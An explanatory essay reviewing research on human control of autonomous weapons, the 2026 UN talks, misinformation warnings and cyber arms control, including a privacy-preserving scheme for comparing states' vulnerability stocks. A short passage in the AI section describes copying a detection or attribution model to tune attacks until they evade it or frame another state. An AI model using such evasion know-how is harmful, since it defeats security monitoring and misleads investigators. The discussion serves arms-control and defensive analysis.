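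The concept of human control is vague at the edges, but it still rules some things out. An operator who approves strikes by reflex does not exercise it on any reasonable reading. The laws of war already rest on principles that nobody can define exactly, such as military necessity, and armies still have to apply them. The elements that Article 36 listed also give designers things to test, such as how many seconds an operator has. The vagueness is a better reason to write the requirements out than to drop them.

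A more difficult objection to human control is that machines may make fewer mistakes than people. Riebe and colleagues cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who argued in 2019 that if a system picks targets more precisely than stressed commanders do, letting it choose would be consistent with the laws of war. A frightened 20-year-old at a checkpoint is an imperfect safeguard. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians, anyone who insisted on human control would have to justify the additional deaths.

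Riebe and colleagues answer that precision is not enough. Miller goes further and argues that software can only follow stand-ins for moral rules, such as "shoot armed figures in a certain uniform who are not close to anyone else". Such a rule may work for months and then fail when a soldier tries to surrender with a rifle still on his back. Miller thinks machines will probably never match the judgement of competent commanders in such cases.

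This reply is convincing for towns full of civilians but, as Miller accepts, less so for simpler settings. Control comes in degrees, and a weapon that learns and adapts can still be under some control. A commander can switch off the learning during a mission, use a small warhead with a short range, and send the weapon only to trenches in areas that civilians left long ago. Miller would prohibit weapons with humans out of the loop but allow some with humans on the loop under strict conditions. How strict those conditions should be depends partly on error rates in real combat, which armed forces have little reason to publish.

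The third objection, from the opposite direction, is that advice on designing a better interface for an autonomous weapon may make the weapon respectable. A government could point to its yes/no button and its value sensitive design process, and then buy more of the weapons. The choice of texts adds to this worry. The method is supposed to cover everyone a technology affects, but the documents come from governments, companies, experts and campaigners, so the views of people who live where the weapons would strike appear only second-hand.

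In defence of Riebe and colleagues, a strict requirement for human control also effectively bans every weapon that cannot meet it. Their advice is also useful for weapons that already have an operator, which are spreading. Ukraine, for example, has come to rely heavily on semi-autonomous drones, according to Miller. The danger of legitimising the weapons seems greatest where the requirement is voluntary, because a state can then adopt the vocabulary without giving operators time to decide. Diplomats in Geneva have been arguing about whether to make the requirement binding.

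### The UN talks at the end of 2026

The expert group agreed on a text eight years after the meetings that Riebe and colleagues studied. Its report of 4 September 2026 contains elements for a future instrument. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The description lists identification separately, which resolves part of the confusion the 2020 study found.

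Other parts of the wording remain open. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) calls it a mixed success. Earlier versions, including the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the weapon and its components to be "functionally integrated", but the final text requires only that they operate together. Sari says this could cover a loose network in which one sensor spots a target, another checks it and a third unit fires, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. It may then be impossible to say in advance what the weapon system consists of.

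The description also seems to exclude weapons whose operators approve by reflex. Pressing a button is a human intervention, so on a literal reading such a weapon is not autonomous, and rules for autonomous weapons would not apply to it. They would apply only if states read "intervention" as a considered act rather than any human act.

By September 2025, delegates were using different words for control and debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) recorded. The draft of August 2026 required human judgement and control, and also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to an ICRC working paper (2026). Predictability, reliability and explainability were among the six most frequent values in the 2018 documents. The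 ICRC still used the older phrase in November, when it called on states to preserve "meaningful human control" in the title of its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

The treaty's 128 member states met that month to decide what to do with the text. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that nearly 100 of them wanted to negotiate a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, but that the United States and others opposed a mandate to do so. Because the CCW works by consensus, a large majority was not enough. On 21 November the states settled for a mandate to begin drafting an instrument on the use of these weapons. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while the campaign Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator.

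The drafting is to take two years, and a binding agreement is not achievable for now, according to Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026). Countries are already developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention, as AFP reported in Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). At the end of 2026, states had an agreed description and a plan to write rules, but no treaty requiring human control.

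### Warnings about misinformation and cyber attacks

In civilian life, too, software often identifies something and a person then decides. PEASEC's research on misinformation, from the browser plug-in TrustyTweet in 2019 to the study *From TikTok to Telegram* in 2026, deals with a familiar case, deciding whether to believe a post.

A platform can train an algorithm on posts that fact-checkers have labelled true or false, and let it delete whatever it classes as false. Because false posts are usually a small minority, even an accurate algorithm can flag more true posts than false ones. If 100 of 10,000 posts are false and the algorithm classifies 95 per cent of both kinds correctly, it flags 95 false posts and 495 true ones. About five in six of its warnings are wrong, so a user who accepts them all by reflex would be badly misled.

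Katrin Hartwig and Reuter tried to leave the judgement with the user. Their plug-in points out warning signs in a tweet that anyone can check, such as strings of capital letters or too many exclamation marks, and explains why they may matter, but it does not declare the tweet false. They call this a white-box approach, in contrast to a black box that gives a verdict without reasons. They hoped that neutral hints would also provoke less defiance than a label saying "fake". They developed the design further through evaluations with 27 participants.

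That is enough people to find faults in an interface, but too few to show that users become better at spotting falsehoods. The signs also concern style, so a falsehood written in a calm tone with normal punctuation would go unnoticed. Still, unlike the operator with 40 strikes an hour, the plug-in's user gets a reason that can be checked and as much time as they want.

PEASEC's HAICC project studies human-AI collaboration in cybersecurity, where analysts must decide which of a system's many alerts point to a real attack. They must decide quickly, because an intruder may be copying files while they check.

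## Arms control and verification in cyberspace

Some of the intruders that security analysts try to detect work for other states. More and more armed forces have cyber units. The computer scientist Thomas Reinhold has studied whether states can limit these units as they have limited nuclear and chemical weapons. His dissertation, *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (Reinhold, 2023), brings together 12 publications on the question. Reuter supervised the dissertation and co-authored 10 of the publications. According to the author statements, Reinhold wrote most of the text, and Reuter mainly helped to structure the papers and refine their arguments.

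### What is a cyber weapon?

The best-known candidate for a cyberweapon is Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel developed to sabotage a nuclear enrichment plant in Iran. It secretly changed the settings of the plant's control software. An attack like this combines a vulnerability, a flaw in a program; an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to get in; and a payload, the code that does the damage. A treaty would have to state which of these it limits. Limiting knowledge of vulnerabilities would be awkward, since the people who repair programs need it too.

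*Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) discusses Sommer and Brown's definition of a weapon as directed force whose user can control its release, roughly predict its effects, and avoid harming friends or bystanders. Malware that spreads by itself could black out a city without meeting this definition. Other definitions depend on the damage an attack did or on the attacker's purpose, which experts can judge only after the attack, too late to prevent it.

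In 2021, Reinhold and Reuter proposed classifying malicious software by technical features that an expert can measure before anyone uses it, which avoids guessing at motives. But the expert still needs a copy of the software, and a state with a good cyber weapon will not want to hand one over.

### Why inspectors cannot count software

Inspections run into the same reluctance. Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Verification in Cyberspace*, compare the problem with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitored Iran's nuclear programme under an agreement that took effect in 2016. Its inspectors could enter facilities, count equipment, take samples, and install seals and cameras. Here is how the steps might go under two imaginary treaties, one allowing a plant 5,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium and the other allowing a cyber unit 100 exploits:

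| Step | Enrichment plant | Cyber unit |
|---|---|---|
| Find the items | Centrifuges fill a large building that stays in one place | The unit can store its files anywhere, even in a state outside the treaty |
| Count them | Inspectors walk along the rows | A soldier can copy a file a thousand times in seconds |
| Tell permitted from forbidden | Samples show how far the plant has enriched the uranium | The unit may need the same exploit to test its own defences |
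| Keep surplus items out of use | Seals and cameras show whether anyone restarts a machine | Deleting a file does not remove its copies |
| Protect the state's secrets | Inspectors can count machines without learning to build one | Anyone who reads an exploit can use it, or repair the flaw |

Even a search of every computer could miss files, because encryption can hide them in what looks like empty disk space. The most serious problem, listed in the last row, is that an exploit for a secret flaw may be worthless once outsiders have seen it, whereas a missile still works after inspectors have counted it. A state that cooperated could therefore lose a capability it had only agreed to limit.

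### What ten experts thought

Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023), in *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, compared the obstacles in the research literature with the views of 10 experts. Helene Pleil, of the Digital Society Institute at ESMT Berlin, interviewed them online in December 2021 and January 2022. They came from Germany, the United States and Switzerland, and included researchers on arms control and cybersecurity as well as people involved in making policy. Pleil then sorted their answers by topic, using 13 codes taken from the literature and six that she added as she read. The main obstacles were:

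- **Definitions.** More than half the experts raised this problem. One said that a cyber weapon was "just a script", and some doubted that the term made sense at all.
- **Ordinary uses.** The techniques for attacking a network are largely those for protecting it, and spies use them as well as soldiers.
- **Verification.** Making a cyber weapon may take no more than a laptop, so any useful check would have to be extremely intrusive. States fear that inspectors would learn the weaknesses of their defences.
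- **Pace and ownership.** The technology changes quickly, and private companies own most of the infrastructure on which checks would depend.
- **Political will.** States are still finding out what cyber tools can do for them. They also expect rivals to sign a treaty and cheat.

The experts mentioned politics and definitions most often, and they gave politics more weight than the literature does. Because they saw no chance for verification, Reinhold and colleagues concluded that agreements should ban certain actions rather than the tools. This recommendation became the title of ESMT Berlin's *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves* (2024). A ban on shutting down hospitals, for example, would apply whether the attacker used a sophisticated worm or a stolen password, and new software would not make it outdated.

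The interviews are better evidence of what worries specialists than of which problems are insoluble. Ten people cannot represent the field, and few of them had a technical background, which the authors admit may have made them too pessimistic about technology. Some had also written parts of the literature that the study compared with their answers. One question in the printed interview guide was what "unsolvable problems" make cyber arms control impossible, a wording that invites pessimistic answers. The interviews also took place just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have changed the experts' views.

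### Can states change cyberspace?

Reinhold had already argued in *Myth #11* (2019) that arms control in cyberspace is possible. In the verification chapter, Reinhold and Reuter argue that cyberspace differs from land, sea, air and space because people made it and can change how it works. The engineers who write the internet's technical rules could, in principle, build in what inspectors need.

This contradicts the interview study, in which the same two men, with Pleil, reported that no technological regulation of cyberspace would work, though they added that research might still solve the technical problems. The verification chapter's practical proposals are also more modest than its argument, since they leave the internet as it is. Inspectors would measure a military data centre's power supply, cooling, bandwidth, outside connections and staff. A sudden doubling would suggest that the state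 was building up its cyber forces. In more intrusive checks, inspectors would record which networks the centre contacts and search its traffic for known exploits.

If a laptop is enough to make a cyber weapon, measuring electricity use cannot show how many such weapons a state has. Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge that a fixed limit on electricity use would allow more computing every few years as chips improve. Checks on network traffic also miss exploits for flaws that nobody else knows about, although stored records might reveal them later.

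The experts therefore seem right that nobody could verify a limit on the number of cyber weapons. Reinhold and Reuter make a good case for checking other things, such as whether a military network contacted a particular computer on a particular day. Records of such contact would help enforce a ban on actions, because enforcement depends on finding out who broke the ban.

### Who carried out the attack?

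Attribution, or identifying who is behind a cyber attack, is difficult because attackers often work through hijacked computers in other countries and can leave misleading traces. In December 2015, an attack on Ukrainian power companies cut off electricity to up to 230,000 people for one to six hours. The attackers' internet addresses pointed to Russia, and Russian hackers were immediately blamed. Reinhold and Reuter note that the addresses alone were not sufficient evidence, though the dissertation does not clear Russia.

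In the interview study, Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter wrote that investigators had often attributed attacks reliably in recent years and had overcome the technical difficulties. In another paper from 2023, Reinhold and Reuter called attribution "problematic". Both can be true, because reliable attribution takes time. A government that wants to impose sanctions can wait months for a careful investigation, but one that expects a second attack within hours cannot, and it may blame its usual enemy.

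That paper proposes a way for a wrongly accused state to defend itself. Its military and intelligence services would record the time, the networks involved and the amount of data for every connection between their networks and the outside world, but not the content. Each entry would carry a cryptographic signature that depends on the earlier ones, so anyone could detect a later change. If the victim traced an attack to a hijacked server in a neutral country, the accused state could produce its records to show that it had not contacted that server.

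The records would have to go back far enough to cover the attack. Reinhold and Reuter cite security reports in which attackers went unnoticed for an average of 146 days in 2016 and 56 days in 2019. Storage would be cheap because the entries are short pieces of text, and most of these networks already keep similar logs for their own security.

A guilty state could still produce records that show no attack if it had acted through a criminal group or from a rented office that the system did not cover. Reinhold and Reuter accept this and say that the records' value depends on the state's credibility. The system is therefore least useful between bitter enemies, who are also the most likely to accuse each other wrongly. It would at least force a cheating state to prepare a separate route in advance, and it could rule out a direct attack from the networks it covers.

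### Comparing secret stockpiles

Reinhold's most fully developed measure is the system for comparing stocks of secret vulnerabilities. The US National Security Agency kept one exploit, EternalBlue, for its own use, but in 2017 other attackers used it in the WannaCry and NotPetya malware campaigns, which caused enormous damage. If two rival states know of the same flaw, neither can be sure that an attack using it would still work, and both remain exposed to it. Both might prefer that the manufacturer fix it, but neither wants to show the other its list of vulnerabilities.

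*ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn et al., 2023) describes a way for states to find security flaws they have in common without revealing their lists. For example, state A might hold flaws in a mail program, a router and a phone, while state B holds the same router flaw and another in a printer, and state C holds one in a power-station controller. The only match is the router flaw held by A and B.

1. Each state describes each flaw in a standard form, giving the product, the type of weakness and the name of the faulty function. Software turns the description into a hash, a string of characters that is always the same for the same description.
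2. The states fill up their lists with random dummy entries until all the lists are equally long. Nobody can then tell that C has only one real flaw.
3. For each entry, a state supplies two secret random numbers, one meaning "match" and the other "no match".
4. The states' computers compare the lists by multi-party computation, a cryptographic method for calculating a joint result from inputs that stay secret.
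5. The calculation produces one of the two numbers for each entry. Everyone sees these numbers, but only the state that supplied them knows what they mean.

A and B each learn that another state has the router flaw, though not which one. C learns that nobody else has submitted its flaw. A and B can then decide whether to inform the manufacturer.

The joint calculation is necessary because hashes alone would not protect the lists. In an earlier prototype, the states stored their hashes in a shared database. Any state could have secretly hashed likely descriptions and searched the database for matches. In the final design, no state has the others' hashes, so every comparison needs the others' participation.

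Reinhold and colleagues estimated that a comparison would take about 31 minutes for five states with up to 500 flaws each, and more than eight hours for 15 states with 1,000 each. They based these estimates on timing a random calculation of about the same size, not the finished system, but even a large error would hardly matter to diplomats who run the comparison weekly.

The design depends on two larger assumptions: that a state will want to give up a flaw once it knows another state has it, and that experts in different countries will describe the same flaw identically. A state might instead hurry to use the flaw before the other state reports it. And if A's experts name one function as faulty and B's name another, the system finds no match. More detailed descriptions would make such missed matches more likely, while vaguer ones could produce false matches. The authors leave testing whether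 experts' descriptions agree in practice to later research.

The simplest way for a state to cheat is to leave its best flaws off the list, since the cryptography that protects submitted flaws cannot reveal withheld ones. A state can also submit flaws that it doesn't have. If state B suspects that state A can break into a certain mail program, B can submit a plausible guess. A match would tell B that another state has such a flaw and might persuade A to give it up, while B loses nothing. Reinhold and colleagues describe this trick for the prototype. Their final design slows guessing because every guess requires a joint comparison, but it does not check that a submitted flaw exists.

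ExTRUST cannot verify disarmament, but it could help states that already want to reduce their stocks of software flaws find the ones they could most easily give up. The number they would find is uncertain. Reinhold and Reuter cite a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND, in which outsiders discovered and published about 5.7 per cent of a secret stock within a year. That rate would mean fewer than 30 flaws out of 500, although the stocks of states that search the same products may overlap more.

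### AI in cyber weapons

In a 2022 chapter that forms part of the dissertation, Reinhold and Reuter expected AI to spread quickly in this area because cyber units have ever more data to examine and ever less time to react. Defensive software might block an attack, or even strike back, before anyone has looked at the evidence. The operator formally in charge may accept its advice without question, as with the strike recommendations for autonomous weapons. If nobody can reconstruct why the software reacted, a government cannot give its rival an explanation that might calm a crisis.

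They also expected AI to make attribution harder. False evidence could lead a system trained on past attacks to attribute a new one to the wrong state. An attacker who obtained the model and its training data could build a copy, then adjust an attack until the copy failed to detect it or attributed it to someone else.

The same abilities could help inspectors. Attackers usually change code before they reuse it, so a search for exact copies fails, but AI can recognise a modified version. This could help track the spread of cyber weapons and identify attackers by their habits and favourite tools. Reinhold and Reuter also suggest a sealed AI system that examines a state's software and reports only whether it is a weapon. The inspectors would never see the code, which would remove the biggest obstacle to an inspection.

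A digital seal shows only that nobody has changed the AI system, not that its answers are right. The states would first have to agree on examples of weapons from which it could learn, which brings back the problem of defining a weapon. They would also want to examine the system before trusting it, and what they learn may help them deceive it. Arms control specialists would have to work with AI researchers, who would test whether someone can fool the model. In the ExTRUST paper, Reinhold and colleagues similarly urge computer scientists to take responsibility for the peaceful development of cyberspace.

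The 2022 chapter is mostly about AI that sorts data and makes quick decisions. AI models can now find serious flaws in software, a use that the ExTRUST paper mentions only briefly. This probably makes some of Reinhold's proposals more useful and others less so. Rival states that run similar models on the same program should find more of the same flaws, which would give ExTRUST more matches. Manufacturers can run such models too, so secret flaws may lose their value sooner. But a cyber unit that can find a new flaw whenever it needs one has less reason to keep a stock, so an agreement to reduce stocks would restrain it less. Searching for flaws on a large scale takes a lot of computing power, so measuring data centres might become more informative, unless the unit rents that power from a commercial provider.

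### Small steps before a treaty

These measures can begin without a general ban on cyber weapons. Reinhold and Reuter describe arms control as a gradual process that often starts with the few things enemies can agree on. The first nuclear arms control agreement, in 1963, banned only tests above ground, in space and under water, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1970. During the Cold War, specialists from both sides also discussed how to secure weapons against accidents, which neither side wanted, and these talks often led to wider negotiations.

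States have taken comparable steps in cyberspace. In 2013 and 2016, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted voluntary measures under which its members name contact points for cyber incidents, update the details every year and exchange information about threats. The contact points do not stop attacks, but they give a government someone to ask before it retaliates. A UN expert group agreed in 2015 that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure or attack each other's computer emergency response teams. These norms are not binding, and the next UN group failed to reach a consensus in 2017.

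Reinhold's technical measures could begin on a similarly small scale. Two friendly states could try ExTRUST on a few old vulnerabilities to see whether their experts describe the same vulnerability in the same way. A single state could start keeping tamper-proof connection records without anyone else's agreement. It could then offer those records as evidence the next time another government accused it, though they would cover only the networks it had chosen to record.
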